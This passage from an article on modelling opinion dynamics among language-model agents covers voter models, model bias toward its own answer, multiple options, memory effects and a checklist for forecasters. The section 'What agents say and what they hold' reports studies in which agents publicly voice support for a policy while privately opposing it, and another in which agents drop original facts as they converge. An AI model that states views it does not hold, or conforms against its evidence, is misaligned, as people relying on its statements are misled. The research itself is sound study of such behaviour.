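|---|---|---|---|---|
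| Four debatable claims, such as the merits of remote work | −0.2 to 1.0 | −1.0 to 1.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 | −0.3 to 0.0 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On debatable claims, the agents averaged their opinions. On settled facts, Claude and GPT-5.5 populations converged on the model's own answer wherever they started, while Gemini populations averaged even about the shape of the Earth. The 2023 consensus therefore probably came from both averaging and movement toward the model's own answer, although Yang tested newer models than Chuang and colleagues could have used.

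A population that ends near 0 on the flat-Earth question might have stopped there only because the scale ends. Yang ruled this out with facts whose answers lie in the middle of the scale, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (71%). Qwen populations ended near 71 whether they started at 15 or 90.

Language models can be biased even on debatable topics. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, studied pairs of agents that argued for five rounds about 12 topics, including whether pizza is better than sushi. In most of their six models, bias towards the model's own position outweighed the partner's influence. Their agents exchanged arguments and mostly ran on small models, which may explain why their result differs from Yang's.

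The test must be interpreted differently for a voter model, because majorities can grow or shrink. The table shows the expected result for 1,000 fully connected accounts when 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of them start with opinion A.

| Process | Average final shares of A | Slope | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear voter model (q = 1) | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Majorities grow (q = 2) | 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% | 2 | 0 |
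| Even split repairs itself (q = 0.5) | 50% each time | 0 | 0 |
| Agents always adopt the model's favourite, A | 100% each time | 0 | +50 points |

An average shift away from 0 therefore proves that there is a favourite, which a slope of 0 does not. In the linear model, if runs continue to consensus, 25 runs from each start give the average shift a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. Shorter runs are less noisy, and stopping early doesn't change the expected share, which stays constant in this model. If there is a shift, the forecaster can measure the intrinsic bias with the exact wording of the question and add it to the response function.

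### Three or more options, and no opinion

In the linear model, additional options hardly change the time to consensus. With M equally popular options and everyone in contact, the average is

N·(M − 1)·ln[M/(M − 1)]

With 1,000 accounts, the average time to consensus is 693 sweeps for two options, 811 for three and 975 for twenty, and it never exceeds 1,000 however many options there are. According to *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model*, if N accounts start with M options, about M/(1 + Mt/N) options remain after t sweeps, as long as t is well below N. Of 20 options, about 10 remain after 50 sweeps and 4 after 200, so most of the time to consensus is spent eliminating the last few.

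Grouping the options into "A" and "not A" does not change the forecast for A in the linear model (q = 1), because A's gains and losses depend only on its own share. For other values of q, it can reverse the forecast. Suppose 400 accounts hold A, 300 hold B and 300 hold C, and an account switches only if two randomly consulted contacts hold the same other option (q = 2). A gains 96 accounts per sweep and loses 72, so it grows and will most likely win. A forecaster who treats B and C as one opinion held by 600 accounts would calculate a loss of 144 per sweep and predict that A will lose.

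Extra options also make personalised feeds more divisive. With two options, a million accounts split permanently once the personal source determines about 10% of turns. With 20 options, the equations in *Filter Bubble effect* give a threshold of roughly 6%. In populations too small for their number of options, the threshold falls with the number of options M as M^(−2/5). Simulations confirmed the corresponding dependence on population size, although the equations gave the wrong constant with 200 options. Several camps of unequal size can survive above the threshold. If the source determines more than half of turns, even an opinion with one supporter can last.

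Opinions can also differ in strength. On the seven-point scale of the ship debates, an agent had to take four single steps to get from strong disagreement to mild agreement. If it accepts a step on half of its turns, the change takes 8 turns on average, compared with 2 for a single switch between two opinions. A binary count of the same population shows no change for several rounds, and then many agents appear to change sides at once.

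In later network experiments by Cau and colleagues, Llama agents that started at the two extremes spread into intermediate positions, which a two-opinion model cannot represent. This happened even when they spoke only to agents that had started on their own side. When all links joined opposite camps, a minority of 10 in 100 drew most of the population towards agreement. Gemma agents stayed at their starting positions on every network until the prompt also described their neighbours' opinions. With that change, opinions moved on networks with enough links between the camps.

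Some agents have no opinion at all. In a pilot run, Nasim and Fay let agents choose their own starting opinions, and every agent hedged and scored exactly 0. They adopted the usual fix of assigning starting attitudes, but a population told to disagree may not resemble one that would never have disagreed. In experiments by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, no population that started neutral polarised on its own.

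An undecided state can change the time forecast drastically. Suppose an account that meets a disagreeing contact first becomes undecided, and then adopts the opinion of the next decided contact it meets. No step here favours majorities by more than their share. However, the larger side wins over more of the undecided and also loses fewer of its own members to doubt. If a is the share holding A, b the share holding B and u the share undecided, then

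d(a − b)/dt = u·(a − b)

Near an even split, a third of accounts are undecided, so a lead grows by about a third per sweep. If every account can interact with every other, 1,000 accounts need roughly 25 sweeps to agree, compared with 693 when there are only two opinions. The forecaster can check whether real agents behave this way by offering "undecided" as an answer and counting how often agents switch directly from one side to the other.

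An agent at the midpoint may be firmly neutral or unsure. Brockers and colleagues distinguish the two using the entropy of the model's answers, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several answers. Agents with high entropy moved less predictably in the next round. A forecast can therefore need different response functions for two populations with the same average opinion.

### What agents say and what they hold

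A two-opinion voter model can't represent an agent that states one opinion in public and holds the other in private. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, put 20 agents in each of 100 scenarios, such as a meeting about a return-to-office rule. Prompts gave 16 of the agents reasons to privately oppose the policy and gave the other 4 agents reasons to support it. When asked in private, the agents stated these views. In the group discussion, between 64% and 94% of the opponents' statements were neutral or supportive, depending on which of eight models ran the agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro the figure was 79%, so about 17 of the 20 agents would have seemed neutral or supportive, although 16 opposed the policy.

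Some of this came from the prompts, which described the policy as popular and told opponents to fit in. After YS removed both, the range was still 52–92%. The keyword scoring underestimated conformity by about 12 points when checked against human ratings for one model.

Public consensus of this kind could collapse if one agent voiced serious concerns and asked whether it was alone. When YS tested this, opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48 of 100 scenarios with GPT-4o, in at most 26 with any other model, and in none with Kimi-K2.7. An agent that mentioned several others who shared its concerns had more effect on GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 than one that cited a poll in which 80% were opposed. The agents had also misjudged the group. After the discussion, GPT-4o agents estimated on average that 49% of members privately opposed the policy.

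Private views can shift as well. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, November 2026), some agents wrote a private reply, which no other agent read, before writing a public one. The average variance of their positions, which ran from −1 to 1, fell from 0.57 to 0.17 in the private replies and 0.18 in the public ones. YS fixed each agent's private belief in the prompt, whereas Fadel and colleagues gave agents only a starting position and told them they could change it, which probably explains the different results.

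An agent's private opinion can differ from the public one that others copy, so a forecaster can model them as separate variables. The private opinion needs its own response function, measured by asking the agent questions and telling it that nobody else will see its answers. Without these measurements, the forecast applies only to public votes and may fail if voting becomes anonymous.

### Votes without reasons

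Homogenisation can affect positions, arguments or both, and researchers need to measure the two separately. Fadel and colleagues measured positions in an experiment where 25 agents with different occupations discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or political ideology for ten rounds. The agents ran on one of three small open models and exchanged only text. A separate language model then placed each text on a seven-point scale. Its labels were within one step of a human annotator's for 92.5% of texts.

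For each group, the same agents also ran alone, seeing only their own earlier replies. The loss due to interaction is the variance remaining in the solo run minus the variance remaining in the group. Solo agents lost 44% of their variance on average. Groups lost 86% when everyone read everyone, 82% in a network of two blocks, and 70% in a small-world network with 6 neighbours each. In 98 of 108 comparisons, the group ended less varied than the solo agents.

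The groups began with half of their agents on each side, but in 53 of the 108 runs every agent that held a position ended on the same side. Positions also became more extreme on average, whereas solo agents became more moderate. If the agents had simply averaged their positions, the groups would have ended close to neutral, so a growing majority, the model's own lean, or both seem more likely explanations.

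Fadel and colleagues found that variance first fell to half its starting value in round 2.8 on average. But for solo agents, almost all of the loss of variance came between rounds 1 and 2, and only the first prompt told agents how strongly to word their position. A forecaster who fitted a copying rate to these two rounds would count part of that early drop as influence.

They also tested three ways to slow the loss through prompts:

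- **Private Anchor** has each agent write a private reply first, and tells it to lean on its own view in public.
- **Order-balanced debate** hides names, merges near-duplicate arguments and asks for the agent's answer twice, with the two sides in opposite orders. The agent's position changes only if both answers move it the same way. An agent that has stopped changing also has to respond to a devil's advocate.
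- **Role grounding** makes each agent start from an observation about its own occupation and rejects agreement as a reason.

All three delayed the halving by about one round, and none prevented it in most runs. Order-balanced debate did best, raising the final variance from 0.11 to 0.23. Every agent ended in the same position in 21 runs without it and in none with it. The model that scored positions was also part of this method, so the measurement of the gain isn't fully independent of the method.

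Experiments with role grounding show that agents' arguments can stay varied even when their positions converge. Fadel and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess an agent's occupation from its text. By the tenth round, it was right 18% of the time for ordinary groups, barely above the 16% expected by chance, and 74% of the time for groups with role grounding. The groups whose texts became most distinctive did not keep significantly more varied positions.

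The reverse also happens. In the ship debates that started with two extreme camps, Mistral agents repeated a small stock of sentences, and only about 22% of their persuasive statements were unique. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares essays by people and by language models on the same public debates. In *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Prompting the models for diversity recovered only about half of the distinct human arguments. Supporting arguments remained alike even when the researchers fixed the main argument, so assigning agents to opposite sides does not by itself produce varied reasons.

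Agents can drop information as they reach agreement. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes a discussion in which positions converged while the share of the original facts that agents still mentioned fell from 100% to 40%. One agent reversed its position as its own share fell to 28.6%. This is a single case, but it shows a loss of information that can't be detected by counting votes.

The multistate voter model gives a benchmark for how quickly a population loses arguments. If 25 agents start with 25 different arguments and copy one another at random, about 25/(1 + t) arguments remain after t sweeps, or 5 after four sweeps. A faster loss would suggest that agents are drawn to the same few arguments, while a slower loss would suggest that they keep inventing new ones. To use this benchmark, researchers have to label the main argument of every text, which a language model can do if people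 check a sample.

Reasons also change how strongly agents respond to one another. In Yang's experiments, replacing a peer's number with a written argument raised GPT-5.5's response from 0.18 to 0.35 and lowered DeepSeek's from 0.43 to 0.27, where 1 means that an agent adopts the peer's opinion completely. Yang then measured how far a group of written opinions moved an agent, and ran discussions among six agents. Claude and GPT-5.5 agents responded to the group and converged, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen agents barely responded and stayed divided. DeepSeek had the strongest response to a single number, so ranking the models by that response would have given the wrong order for convergence. A response function measured with bare votes may therefore not apply to agents that exchange arguments.

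### Agents that remember

In a voter model only current opinions count, and language models come close to this in one respect. Yang found that Claude and GPT-5.5 agents, the only ones that changed their opinions, held on to their latest opinion and gave almost no weight to their first one.

This finding also limits the slope test, whose formula assumes that agents stay attached to their first opinion. If they are attached to their latest opinion, any steady pull η eventually takes the population to the favoured position, and the slope after t rounds is (1 − η)^t. With η = 0.05, the slope is 0.81 after 4 rounds and 0.13 after 40. A slope near 1 in a short test doesn't rule out a slow drift, so the test has to run for as many rounds as the forecast covers.

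Influence can also wear off. Brockers and colleagues found that both the partner's influence and the model's biases decayed over the rounds, and that opinions changed little after the first one or two exchanges. If two agents each move a fifth of the way towards the other every round, less than 1% of the gap between them is left after ten rounds. If that fraction instead starts at a fifth and decays by a factor of e every two rounds, about 31% is left, and the gap hardly shrinks after that.

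In a voter model, a switching rate that decays as e^(−t/τ) limits total change to what would normally happen in τ sweeps. With τ = 2, a linear population that would otherwise need 693 sweeps to reach consensus stops changing long before it gets close. Growing reluctance helps the majority when it restarts after every switch, but not here, because every agent becomes harder to move at the same pace.

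Agents may also reverse a change of opinion. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) tracked how far agents moved towards the views of planted extremists. After one round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents had moved nearly as far as agents running on three other models. By the last round, the drift among its ordinary agents had fallen 70%, from 2.46 to 0.74. Measuring the response after only one round would have overestimated the extremists' lasting effect on Claude agents.

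The order of messages matters too. Nasim and Fay gave two campaigns equal budgets to spend early, late or evenly over 25 rounds. In a numerical population without this kind of memory, both sides did best by spending late. In the language-model population, the side supporting the claim did best when the two sides spent at different times, so no pair of schedules was stable. The estimated difference was small and its confidence interval just reached zero, but the same pattern appeared with a second topic and on a second network.

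The best fix is to measure the response function again with prompts that contain real histories, for instance after one, five and ten rounds. If the curves differ, the agent's state has to include the round number or the agent's recent answers, as in the table of memory states from the naming-game experiments. Such a table can still be used to make a forecast, but the model no longer has a single q.

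### Is a binary forecast usable?

These checks need only single agents and small test populations. The cut-offs are rules of thumb.

1. **Offer more answers.** Ask about 200 single agents the question with "undecided" and "another option" allowed. If more than about a tenth choose either, use a model with more than two states, because both the time and the winner may change.
2. **Run the agents alone.** Give them as many rounds as the forecast covers, but no peers. If they change about as much as they do in a group, don't fit a copying model to the group's changes.
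3. **Vary the start.** Begin with A at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and word the question in both directions. If the average shift is clearly different from zero, add a bias before forecasting the winner.
4. **Ask in private.** If private and public answers differ by more than the margin of error, limit the forecast to public votes.
5. **Repeat the measurement later.** If agents respond differently after several rounds, don't forecast a time from the first-round response.
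6. **Decide what the agreement is for.** If the agents are supposed to check one another's work or represent a range of views, a vote forecast is not enough, and someone has to count the distinct arguments as well.
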